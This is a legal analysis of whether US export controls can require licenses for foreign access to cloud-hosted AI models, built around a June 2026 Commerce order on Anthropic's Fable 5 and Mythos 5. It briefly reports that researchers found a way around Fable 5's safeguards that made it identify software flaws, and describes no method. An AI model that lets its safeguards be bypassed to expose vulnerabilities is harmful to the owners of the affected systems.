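# Can US Export Controls Lawfully Restrict Access to Cloud-Hosted AI Models?

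## What do US export controls cover, and what happens when someone uses a hosted model?

United States export controls are federal rules on sending goods, software and technical information to other countries or sharing them with foreign nationals. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the controls on commercial products that also have military uses, known as dual-use products. Until recently, these controls affected artificial intelligence mainly by restricting the advanced chips that train and run AI models.

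Most people who use a leading AI model never receive a copy of it. The model runs on servers that its provider controls, and users reach this hosted model through a web page or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. BIS has said since 2009 that providing a cloud service is not in itself an export. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department nevertheless ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to two of its hosted models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In the Lawfare essay *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) called this the first time the government had enforced export controls against access to an AI model. Whether the law allows such an order depends on what physically happens when a user sends a hosted model a question, and on a few definitions, most of which Congress and BIS wrote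 before anyone sold access to a large language model.

### The statute and the regulations

The Treasury Department administers economic sanctions, the State Department controls weapons exports, and the Commerce Department controls exports of dual-use products (Cremean, 2025, *AI Export Controls*). Commerce's authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Under that act, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which are in parts 730 to 774 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Before ECRA, BIS kept the EAR in force under an emergency powers statute. In ECRA, Congress adopted the regulations as they stood on August 13, 2018, along with any later additions by BIS.

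The U.S. Code's *Authority of the President* section sets out two powers that Congress gave the President in ECRA. Under the first, the President "shall control" the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items subject to US jurisdiction, whether an American or a foreigner moves them. The second covers the activities of US persons anywhere in the world, but only those relating to nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, plants for making chemical weapons precursors, foreign maritime nuclear projects, and foreign military, security or intelligence services. An ordinary license requirement rests on the first power.

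BIS does not have to use all the authority Congress gave it. In part 734, *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the Bureau of Industry and Security notes that the part defines only how far it has exercised its legal authority, not the authority itself. A restriction on hosted models could therefore fall outside the current EAR even if ECRA would let BIS adopt it by amending them. However, BIS cannot use the EAR to regulate an activity that ECRA does not reach.

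### Items: commodities, software and technology

The U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter defines an item as "a commodity, software, or technology." Services are not on that list. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses the same three terms and defines each in part 772, *Definitions of Terms*.

A commodity is any article, material or supply that is not software or technology. Chips and servers are commodities. Software is a collection of programs "fixed in any tangible medium of expression," and a program is a sequence of instructions that a computer can execute, either directly or after conversion. Programmers write human-readable source code, which a compiler turns into object code that the machine runs. This difference matters legally because showing source code to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, but BIS expressly excludes object code from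 that rule.

Technology has a narrower meaning in the EAR than in ordinary speech. BIS defines it as information necessary for the "development," "production," "use," operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing of an item. A jet engine is a commodity, for example, while the drawings and process notes that let a factory build it are technology. Technology can take any form, including speech, a spreadsheet or something a visitor learns by looking. Information outside that definition is not subject to the EAR.

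In ECRA, "technology" "includes" information necessary for the development, production or use of an item, and "export" "includes" certain acts. BIS's regulations use "means" in both definitions. A list that follows "includes" may cover things it doesn't name, so the government has some room to argue that Congress authorized more than BIS has so far claimed. But ECRA refers to an export "with respect to an item," so even a broad reading of "includes" requires an item.

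### Exports and foreign persons

The EAR recognize four movements that matter for AI models.

| Term | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Export | An "actual shipment or transmission out of the United States," in any manner | A company ships a server from Virginia to Toronto, or e-mails a program there |
| Reexport | Sending an item that is subject to the EAR onward from one foreign country to a second one | The Toronto buyer sends the server on to Paris |
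| In-country transfer | A change of end use or end user within one foreign country | The Toronto buyer sells the server to a firm in Montreal |
| Deemed export | Releasing or otherwise transferring technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States | An engineer in Seattle walks a Canadian colleague through source code |

A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected individual under immigration law. The term also covers foreign governments, international organizations, and companies that are not incorporated or organized to do business in the United States. The definition depends on legal status rather than location, so a Canadian on a work visa in Seattle is a foreign person. The recipient's status does not matter for an ordinary export, so sending a file to Toronto is an export even if an American living there opens it. A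 deemed export occurs only when the recipient is a foreign person, and BIS treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

"Release" is also a legal term of art. A release occurs when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals technology or source code, or when someone shares either with that person orally or in writing. It is harder to say how much the person must learn for a release to occur, and much of the argument over hosted models depends on the answer.

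### When an export needs a license

Apart from some exclusions, all items in the United States and all US-origin items anywhere are "subject to the EAR." Most of them need no license. Under part 736, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Prohibitions*, a person may go ahead without a license unless the regulations require one, which they do in two main ways.

The better-known way is the control list. The U.S. Code's *Additional authorities* section requires the Commerce Secretary to keep a list of controlled items, which BIS maintains as the Commerce Control List. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The first digit gives one of ten categories and the letter after it gives one of five groups, so 4E001 is in category 4 (computers) and group E (technology). An exporter finds the entry that describes the item, notes the reason for control, and checks a separate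 chart to see whether that reason applies to the destination country. If it does, the exporter needs a license unless a standing exception applies.

Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list fall into a residual class, EAR99. The International Trade Administration's guide for exporters, *Export Control Classification # (ECCN) and (EAR99)*, describes these items as generally low-technology consumer goods that need no license in most situations. That is true of most of the class, but a new and powerful product can also be EAR99 until BIS writes an entry for it or moves it into a temporary category. In May 2025, BIS rescinded a rule that would have created an entry for model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model.

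The other way is an end-use control, which depends on who will receive an item or what they will do with it. Without a license, no one may "knowingly" export any item subject to the EAR to an end user or for an end use that part 744 prohibits, such as work on chemical weapons. These controls cover even EAR99 items, which are not on the control list, and most of the standing exceptions do not apply. Under BIS's rules, knowledge includes awareness that a prohibited end user or end use is highly probable, and BIS infers that awareness when an exporter consciously disregards or willfully avoids the facts. BIS can also notify a single company, in an is-informed letter, that it now needs a license for certain transactions, as it did in the June 2026 order.

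An end-use control determines which exports need a license but does not expand the definition of "export." BIS has separate rules for US persons who support weapons programs or certain foreign military-intelligence bodies. Those rules rest on the power to regulate conduct and can cover services even when no item subject to the EAR is involved.

### One request from Toronto

Suppose a developer in Toronto is building a program that uses a model hosted in Virginia to sort customer complaints. The program sends an encrypted message over the internet containing the text of a complaint, a short instruction and an API key (a credential that identifies the paying account). The provider's server in Virginia decrypts the message, checks the key and may screen the text for prohibited requests. It then splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each one a number.

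Those numbers go to a group of chips whose memory holds the model weights. The chips combine the numbers with the weights in a very long series of multiplications and additions, which produces a probability for every token that might come next. The server picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, once for each token in the answer. It turns the tokens back into words and sends them to Toronto, often a few at a time as the model produces them.

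When a developer abroad uses a model hosted in the United States, a prompt enters the country and an answer leaves it, along with usage data such as the number of tokens to bill. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (2026) describes the exchange in much the same way and stresses that the user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. The developer receives text but cannot run the model without the provider, and loses access as soon as the provider disables the key. The developer may also have installed the provider's client library, a small program for formatting requests. That software did cross the border, but it contains no part of the model.

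The model's answer could still be subject to export controls, because ECRA covers transmission "in any manner" and technology may be in writing. A reply that explains how to produce a controlled item might itself be technology, but one that labels a complaint "late delivery" is not.

If the same developer, a Canadian citizen, is in Seattle, nothing leaves the country, so there is no ordinary export. The government would need a deemed export, which means a release of technology or source code. Unlike customers, foreign nationals who work directly with the weights at an AI company plausibly do receive technology. Rozenshtein points out that a control on the weights alone would apply to those employees but not to ordinary API users.

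### Downloads, rented chips and foreign data centers

Other ways of using AI across a border can feel much the same to the user and move quite different things.

If the developer downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights the maker has posted for anyone to take, the files travel to Toronto. The developer can then copy them, alter them and run them on local machines, and the maker cannot revoke access. BIS does not regulate unclassified software or technology that someone has made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination," and it gives posting on a public website as an example. Weights posted without such restrictions would ordinarily qualify, so the EAR mostly do not regulate this arrangement, even though it is the only one that gives the developer the entire model.

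With infrastructure as a service, the Toronto firm rents chips in the Virginia data center and decides what to run on them, whereas the provider of a hosted model chooses and runs the model and the customer supplies only the prompts. The chips are commodities, and BIS lists the advanced ones, but they stay in the data center while the customer sends in data and commands. If the customer trains a new model on them and downloads the finished weights to Toronto, a model has left the United States, even though the data center's owner sold only computing time.

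A provider may also copy its own weights to a data center abroad, in Frankfurt for example, to give European customers faster replies. If the weights are an item, this looks like an export to Germany, even though no customer ever receives them. The Toronto developer cannot tell from a reply whether it came from Virginia or Frankfurt. The Frankfurt copy would remain a US-origin item, so moving it to Singapore would be a reexport, and giving it to another German company would be an in-country transfer. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's rules, sending or storing unclassified software or technology is not an export if strong end-to-end encryption protects it and nobody intentionally stores it in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. Weights stored abroad as an encrypted backup could fit that exception. But running them requires the data center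 to decrypt them, and the exception covers only sending, taking and storing.

For a model hosted in Virginia, the government must identify a controlled item, whether the weights, the software around them or the answer, and show that this same item left the country or that someone released it to a foreign person. That test is hard to meet for the Toronto request because the weights, which are the easiest item to identify, stay in Virginia, and the answer sent to Toronto is seldom something BIS controls.

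## What has BIS said about cloud services since 2009?

BIS has issued three advisory opinions on cloud computing, in January 2009, January 2011 and November 2014. An advisory opinion is a letter in which BIS explains how it interprets the EAR for a set of facts that someone has described to it. All three predate commercial language models, but they are still the closest thing to an official answer on whether a company exports anything when it lets a foreign customer use software that stays on a server in the United States.

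### January 2009: rented computing power

In October 2008, a company asked BIS how the EAR apply to businesses that let customers store data or run programs on remote computers. Some offered cloud computing, and others offered grid computing, which links scattered and often dissimilar machines. Customers had to download some software before they could connect. The company said that this software was generally open source and that a provider could not see which applications its customers ran.

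The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) answered five questions on January 13, 2009. The most important was whether the service is subject to the EAR when the provider transfers no software or technology that the EAR cover. BIS said it is not, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user."

BIS looked at what the provider sent rather than what the customer could do with the service. When a customer abroad rents a processor in Virginia, the processor stays there, even if the customer gets as much use from it as an owner would.

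The company also asked about the separate rules on the activities of US persons. BIS accepted that cloud computing is a service and said that those rules can cover services, including ones not subject to the EAR. At the time, a US person needed a license for any service they knew would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. A cloud provider that knew a customer was using its machines to design such a missile would therefore have needed a license, even though it exported nothing.

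BIS also concluded that a cloud provider is not the exporter of data that a customer has stored or computed in the cloud, unless the provider is acting as the agent of a foreign party that has arranged the export. Under the EAR, an exporter is a person in the United States with the authority "to determine and control the sending of items out of the United States." That authority belongs to a principal party in interest, meaning a party that receives the primary benefit of the transaction. BIS reasoned that when a customer exports its data, the customer receives that benefit, not the provider.

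BIS said that a customer abroad gets the primary benefit but is not the exporter, because an exporter must be in the United States. If, under this reasoning, the provider isn't the exporter either, no one clearly is. The lawyer Brian Curran pointed out this gap in Law360's *US Export Controls And Cloud Computing* (2010). He thought it would be absurd if a foreign user could avoid the licensing rules by keeping US software on an American server and sending it on from there.

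The answer is clearer for customers in the United States. In August 2011, the law firm Nixon Peabody gave the example of an American company that puts controlled technical data on a US cloud, where someone in India downloads it. Nixon Peabody expected the government to hold the American company responsible. Braverman and Wong (2013), in *Cloud Computing*, went further and read BIS as saying that only the user could be the exporter. Their reading fits the American company, but they overlooked what BIS wrote about users abroad.

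BIS also dealt with License Exception APP, which allows certain computers to be exported without a license. One condition barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using the exported machines, whether in person or remotely. BIS said the condition still applied if a machine's new owner used it to provide a cloud service, but not if a customer's work could run on many machines at once and nobody could tell which ones. So BIS was already restricting some remote access in 2009, through a condition on exported hardware. The November 2026 rule on advanced chips also works through exports of hardware.

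The company last asked whether a provider must ask about its customers' nationality. BIS said no, because the service is not subject to the EAR. It said a provider that knew of a user's missile work should consider where the user was, but even then did not have to ask about citizenship. The June 2026 order to Anthropic is hard to reconcile with this answer because it made nationality the deciding fact.

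### January 2011: a provider's foreign staff

Some network administrators at cloud providers are foreign nationals, and they can sometimes see what customers store. If a customer stores controlled technology and one of these administrators reads it in the United States, that might be a deemed export. A provider asked BIS whether it needed licenses for these employees.

On January 11, 2011, BIS repeated that providing computational capacity is not subject to the EAR. It also concluded that because a cloud provider is not an "exporter," the provider "would not be making a deemed export." The trade association BSA (2023) quoted the main passage in a later filing.

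Clif Burns objected to this step in Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011). The deemed export rule exists to cover people who send nothing abroad but show controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States, so it makes little sense to say that someone cannot make a deemed export because they are not an ordinary exporter. Burns seems right about the logic, but BIS could have reached the same result on the narrower ground that the customer chose to put the technology on the server and the provider only looked after the machines.

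The letter also created a problem for customers. Braverman and Wong observed that the administrator could not have exported the technology to himself, so if the provider wasn't responsible, the customer had to be. Yet customers rarely know who works in a provider's data center. In *Clicking the “Export” Button*, Schoorl (2012) complained that neither of the first two letters told customers how to comply, and reported that many practitioners were advising clients to keep controlled technology out of the cloud.

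BIS's 2011 opinion covered administrators who monitored or screened customer-generated technology. The lawyer Thomas DeButts noted in 2014 that a foreign employee's access to any other controlled software or technology could still require a license. The opinion therefore offers little protection to an AI company whose foreign researchers work with the company's own model weights, which are not customer data.

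### November 2014: software that nobody downloads

In the 2009 letter, customers supplied the programs and the provider supplied the machines. With software as a service (SaaS), the provider also supplies the program, which customers use on the provider's server. In September 2014, someone asked BIS about "cloud-based storefronts," where customers use all of an application's features online instead of downloading it as they would from an ordinary app store.

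An exporter needs a license to send some encryption software to government customers outside a list of favored countries. The request included the hard question of whether those governments could use the same software in the cloud without a license.

In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts*, dated November 13, 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that foreign users could use software on a server in the United States without an export license. The user sends data to the server and gets processed data back, so "there is no export of software" and no basis for a license requirement. A foreign government agency might thus need a license to download a program but not to use all its functions through a browser. BIS did not suggest that the sensitivity of the software or the identity of the user changed this.

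BIS also said that a company could use a standing license exception to export the encryption software to a non-government recipient in most countries, to set up a storefront on a server there. If government customers then used the software on that server, their use would not be a reexport. For an AI company with a copy of its weights in Frankfurt, this suggests that export controls apply to the transfer to Frankfurt and not to each question that a customer sends to the model.

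BIS qualified the opinion once, saying without explanation that "there may be export of technology in this context." The processed data might itself be technology, for instance if an engineering program returns the design of a controlled part. This possibility mattered little for most software in 2014, but it matters more for a program that can write a technical explanation.

### What the opinions leave out

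The three answers depend on the provider not transferring its software or know-how to users. According to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (November 2026), BIS's historic position was that foreign users could remotely access software on a US server as long as they could not download it and did not receive any code, license key or controlled technology. Morgan Lewis (2014) had warned that cloud providers often break such conditions without noticing.

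Software that a provider sends to help customers connect is the most common example. In 2009 BIS said that such software is outside the EAR if it is publicly available, and that sending it is otherwise an export. The same rule applies to an installed version of a product that the company normally hosts. JD Supra notes that a business offering both may export the installed version even though the online version involves no export.

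Manuals and technical support follow a similar rule. BIS said in 2009 that non-public instructions or consulting services are technology subject to the EAR if they teach the customer how to access and use the computing capacity. A public help page is therefore not subject to the EAR, but a private guide for one foreign customer might be, as might a call in which an engineer explains unpublished details of the system. National Law Review makes the same distinction and adds that this help can be subject to the EAR even when the underlying service is not.

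Most client programs and user guides are probably EAR99 or fall under an exception, so a provider can send them to most countries without a license. But sending them is still an export, so the provider has to classify them and check the destination and the recipient.

The rules on US persons also still apply, and BIS drew on them in its May 2025 guidance about training AI models. The Treasury Department's sanctions are a separate set of rules, and BIS reminded the company in 2009 that it might need a Treasury license to serve certain people or places.

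### Whom an advisory opinion binds

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applications (Classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation* (2024), BIS gives a formal advisory opinion only after reviewing a complete written or electronic request with all the relevant facts. An answer over the phone or an official's remark at a conference therefore does not count as one. Schoorl describes such a conference remark from 2010, when a BIS official reportedly said that saving controlled data to a foreign server is an export.

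BIS's formal view matters because, under its regulations, only BIS decides whether an item or activity is subject to the EAR. But an opinion covers only BIS's interpretation of the EAR. BIS stated in *The Jurisdictional Scope of Commodity Classification Determinations and Advisory Opinions* (2010) that nobody may use an opinion to show that another agency lacks jurisdiction. The State Department, for example, could still treat the same information as weapons data.

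The regulation on Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advisory opinions does not require BIS to keep to an interpretation it has given, and it does not protect companies other than the one that asked. Even if BIS tells a requester that it would be likely to grant a license, it is not obliged to issue one. Another company with the same facts can point to a published letter as evidence of how BIS understood its rules. A company with different facts has a weaker argument, and BIS ended the 2009 letter by warning that "any deviation" from the stated facts might change the requester's obligations.

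BIS has replaced earlier guidance through both letters and rules. Its *Advisory Opinions* page, which lists selected letters, includes one from November 2007 that superseded February 2006 guidance on employees' access to controlled technology. According to an archived BIS list from 2020, BIS interpreted a note to a control list entry in July 2009, then published a rule removing that note in December. All three cloud opinions remain on BIS's list. In Wiley's view, the November 2026 rule narrows BIS's earlier position without entirely overturning it.

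If BIS withdrew the letters, hosted software would not automatically become subject to license requirements. The letters only interpret definitions in the regulations, and BIS would still have to show that someone had exported an item under those definitions. BIS revised the definitions after it had written all three letters, partly to deal with cloud computing (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2016). But the central phrase, "actual shipment or transmission" out of the United States, was already in the 2011 regulations that Schoorl quotes, and it is still there. To require licenses for hosted software, BIS would have to reinterpret that phrase or amend it.

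Meanwhile, an industry has grown that relies on the old reading. DeButts told cloud companies in December 2014 that the three opinions gave them "an effective safe harbor," although they still had to screen their customers and get licenses for any exports of their own. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) credits the 2014 letter with letting SaaS companies grow rapidly without treating every customer interaction as a possible export, but cautions that BIS never meant the letters to be a comprehensive set of rules.

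The companies have told BIS that they depend on the letters. In December 2023, when BIS was considering limits on remote access to advanced chips, BSA, whose members included Microsoft, Oracle, Salesforce and Adobe, urged it to reaffirm "these legal precedents." The three letters addressed particular facts, so "precedents" overstates their status, but the word does describe how the industry had come to treat them.

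### A chat page, an API and a desktop client

The 2014 opinion best fits the case of someone in Toronto who opens a chat page for a model hosted in Virginia. The model, like the storefront's application, stays on the server. The browser downloads some code to display the page and send messages. That download might count as an export if the code is not publicly available, but a license requirement for the code would not normally extend to the model.

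The match is weaker for the model's answer. BIS described a storefront that returned the user's own data in processed form. A language model can do that, for example by summarizing a contract, but it can also supply information that the user never had. If a user asks how to manufacture a controlled component and the model gives correct, unpublished details, BIS's reservation about technology applies directly. This supports controlling that answer, but gives much less support for controlling the whole service, including the contract summaries.

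BIS's 2014 holding may not strictly cover model weights. It held that there was no export of *software*, but the entry it created for model weights in January 2025, and later rescinded, classified them as *technology*. If that classification is right, the provider has to rely on the broader reasoning of 2009, that it has shipped or transmitted no item of any kind. That reasoning still holds for weights that never leave Virginia, unless the answers somehow transmit or release them.

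An API looks more like the rented computing power that BIS considered in 2009, since the customer writes its own program and decides what to do with the results. The provider usually publishes its instructions, and often its client library, which would keep both outside the EAR. The customer's API key differs from the license keys on Wiley's list if, as is usual, it only identifies an account and does not unlock a copy of the model on the customer's computer. The position is less certain for an enterprise customer that gets unpublished documentation or help from the provider's engineers.

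With both the chat page and the API, the provider has a more active role than BIS had in mind in 2009. The company that wrote to BIS said that providers could not see what their customers were running. An AI provider chooses the model, processes every prompt on its own servers and may refuse to answer. A provider that screens prompts is more likely to know that a customer is working on a weapon, which matters under the US-person rules. The provider's role also makes it harder to argue that only the customer controls what leaves the country. BIS could still treat the provider as a mere host, because the customer gets the primary benefit of an answer, but that would stretch its 2009 reasoning.

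None of the opinions directly covers a Canadian who uses the same chat page in Seattle. The closest guidance is BIS's 2009 statement that providers need not ask about nationality. The 2011 opinion is less relevant, even though it concerns deemed exports, because it is about employees who see a customer's technology. In the Seattle case, the government would have to argue that a customer had received the provider's technology.

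Users install a desktop client on their machines, so the provider exports it when someone in Toronto downloads it, unless it is publicly available. The provider has to classify the client, including any encryption features. If the client only sends prompts to Virginia and displays the replies, the 2014 reasoning still covers the model. The analysis changes if the download includes a small model that runs on the user's machine, because the user then has a copy of that model. A provider departs further from the cloud opinions if it installs its main model on a foreign customer's servers, because BIS assumed in those opinions that the model stays with the provider.

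## What did the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models require?

Given BIS's three cloud opinions, an AI company had little reason to expect a license requirement for a model that stayed on its provider's servers. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. By the evening of June 12, it needed a Commerce Department license to offer either model to a foreigner.

### From release to withdrawal

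Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program. The government intervened after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards that made it identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) is the best guide to the dates. The law firm HSF Kramer puts the release of Mythos 5 in April, and other accounts differ over how and when the episode ended.

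Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12. The company then switched off both models for every customer, including Americans, because it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time." Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) and HSF Kramer both report that Commerce gave Anthropic about 90 minutes to comply, while Anthropic wrote that the order took effect immediately. Either way, the company did not have time to check the citizenship of its users, who by its own count numbered in the hundreds of millions.

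Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that the bypass was narrow, that other public models could find the same flaws, and that the same standard would halt every new model release industry-wide. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute. According to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, a senior White House official told Politico that the administration had turned to export controls only as "a last resort," after hours of pleading with Anthropic to cooperate. Rozenshtein recounts that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model and that Anthropic had refused. The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was and who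 had been unreasonable, but neither point settles whether Commerce could use an export rule to deal with the flaw.

On June 26, Lutnick wrote again, this time to Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown. Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5 to organizations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the number of approved institutions at more than 100. The license requirement still applied to everyone else, so the article overstated the change when it described the government as having lifted its block on Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that nothing changed for Fable 5.

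In a statement carried by DW, Anthropic described the approved recipients as US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. A US company is not a foreign person, so Anthropic had never needed a license to serve one inside the country, but it had no way to keep that company's foreign employees out. The June 26 letter removed that problem for the listed organizations. Mythos 5 came back first, for vetted customers, even though it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, which stayed off. Anthropic's foreign engineers could work with Mythos 5 again but, under the letter's terms, still needed a license for Fable 5.

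Lutnick withdrew the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30. He announced on X that "a license is no longer required" to export, reexport or transfer either model, including deemed exports, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. S&P Global (2026) later called the outcome a partial reversal, which better describes the June 26 letter. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back on July 1, though *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) gives the date as June 30. Mythos 5 remained a restricted product, and Anthropic was still consulting the government about which partners should get it, but the company no longer needed a license to add them.

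By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks, in more than 99% of cases, the technique Amazon reported. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Lutnick's June 30 letter also relied on Anthropic's promises to detect and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on releasing current and future models. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the requirement if Anthropic broke those promises or circumstances changed. Anthropic negotiated rather than sue, although one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, went to court on June 23. The models therefore became available again without Commerce conceding anything about the limits of its power.

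### The terms of the June 12 letter

Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. In its central sentence, Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a license before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located." Bloomberg also quoted this sentence in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick expressly included deemed exports, as well as deemed reexports, which occur when someone in one foreign country releases technology to a national of another.

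According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, Lutnick cited the EAR's definitions of the movements he was restricting, Anthropic was to apply through BIS's usual online portal, and the requirement would last until BIS revised or rescinded it in another letter. Lutnick warned of "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

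Anthropic told its customers that the government had ordered it to suspend access by any "foreign national." The letter's wording is narrower in one way, because a lawful permanent resident is a foreign national but not a foreign person under the EAR. A green-card holder in Seattle therefore fell outside the requirement. The wording is also broader, because it covers "any destination worldwide" regardless of the user's citizenship. If answering a prompt from Paris exports the model to France, Anthropic needed a license to serve an American tourist there.

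The central sentence also does not mention access, prompts or an API. It covers exports "of the Mythos or Fable models," which could mean only sending the weights abroad or showing them to foreign staff. On that reading, Anthropic could have left Fable 5 running for the public. The company did not take that risk, which is understandable given the threat of criminal penalties. Lutnick confirmed the broader reading two weeks later, when he wrote in the June 26 letter that safeguards now allowed certain trusted partners "to access the Claude Mythos 5 Model." Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) likewise read the first letter as covering API access, and observed that Commerce appeared to assume it already had the power to regulate remote access.

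Lutnick's letter covered foreigners inside the United States, even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Commerce did not have to include foreigners in the country. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chips at the State Department and the White House, said in *Emergency Pod* (Schneider 2026) that the Biden administration had generally exempted its emerging-technology controls from the deemed export rule because of the effect on American business. Rozenshtein warned that controlling staff access to the weights could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

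Reuters, in iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, reported that Lutnick warned of an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models. Bloomberg wrote that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. The two reports can both be right, because Lutnick made the finding that BIS's regulation calls for without giving the facts behind it. Anthropic also said that the letter contained no specific details of the national security concern.

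Lutnick cited two provisions as legal authority. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50, is the part of ECRA that lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies. It covers the models only if they are technology that the government has properly identified. The second, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, concerns military intelligence.

### How an is-informed letter works

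The first paragraph of BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* (the current text of section 744.22) requires a company to get a license if it knows that an item is going to a military-intelligence use or user in one of the named countries.

Paragraph (b) applies regardless of what the company knows. BIS may tell a company "individually by specific notice" that it needs a license for specific exports because BIS sees an unacceptable risk. The company then has to apply even if it has no suspicions about its customers. BIS can also announce such a requirement in the Federal Register, but a private letter is quicker because it needs no draft rule or comment period. An individual notice applies only to the company that receives it, so it does not restrict a competitor with a similar product.

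The letter imposed a license requirement, so HSF Kramer was formally wrong to call it a cease-and-desist directive. In practice, though, the requirement differed little from a ban. BIS reviews applications under section 744.22 with a presumption of denial, and the section allows only one license exception, for certain government transactions. If BIS had followed its own text, it would have applied the same presumption to a Toronto hospital that wanted Fable 5 as to a Russian intelligence unit.

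Before June 2026, the best-known is-informed letters concerned chips. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has used them fairly regularly for semiconductors and chipmaking equipment bound for China when particular buyers might be involved in work on weapons of mass destruction. The letters have often preceded broader public rules. BIS sent Nvidia one in 2025 about selling certain products to China, according to HSF Kramer.

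A chipmaker that gets such a letter knows to stop shipping the named product to the named country or buyer, and it can keep selling elsewhere. Nobody disputes that a chip is a commodity or that flying one to Shanghai exports it. With Anthropic, Commerce used the same procedure for something that might not be an item, in transactions that might not be exports, and for buyers in every country. The procedure does have the advantage of speed. If a product with hundreds of millions of users really does have a dangerous flaw, a rule that takes months to write will come too late.

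### Does section 744.22 reach every foreign person?

BIS added its military-intelligence controls to part 744 of the EAR in January 2021 to carry out ECRA's instruction on foreign military intelligence services. Section 744.22 covers Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, plus the countries in two further groups, for which BIS lists agencies in Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria. It does not cover Canada, Japan or Germany.

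BIS defines a military-intelligence end user as an intelligence or reconnaissance organization of a country's armed services or national guard. Its examples include Russia's GRU and the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. A different section covers civilian spy agencies. BIS defines a military-intelligence end use narrowly, as supporting one of those military organizations by developing, producing, operating or maintaining items on the US Munitions List or in certain military entries of the Commerce Control List. Using Fable 5 to look for vulnerabilities in a bank's software does not obviously meet that definition.

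The Harvard Law Review essay objects that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence end uses the models made possible. This is a fair criticism of the letter, but it may not matter much legally, because paragraph (b) also covers diversion to an end *user*. The government can say it feared the GRU would obtain Mythos 5, without having to show that the GRU would use it to build or run a munition.

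Geography is the harder problem, but the government has a better textual argument than the mismatch first suggests. In paragraph (b), the named countries describe the military-intelligence body of concern to BIS, not the destination of the export. BIS could therefore require a license for a sale to Singapore if it saw an unacceptable risk that the buyer would pass the item on to Chinese military intelligence. Diversion usually runs through a third country, since exporters already know not to ship directly to a body such as the GRU in Moscow.

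That argument is stronger for a hosted model than for most goods. Without smuggling anything, a GRU officer can open an account through a front company in Toronto or use a stolen API key, and the provider will see an ordinary customer. A license requirement limited to China and Russia would do little to stop him. Anthropic had admitted that it could not check nationality in real time, so Commerce could reasonably doubt that the company could identify an agent using a false name. Semafor also reported that US officials were concerned that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications provider. If that report is correct, the concern about third countries was based on an actual case.

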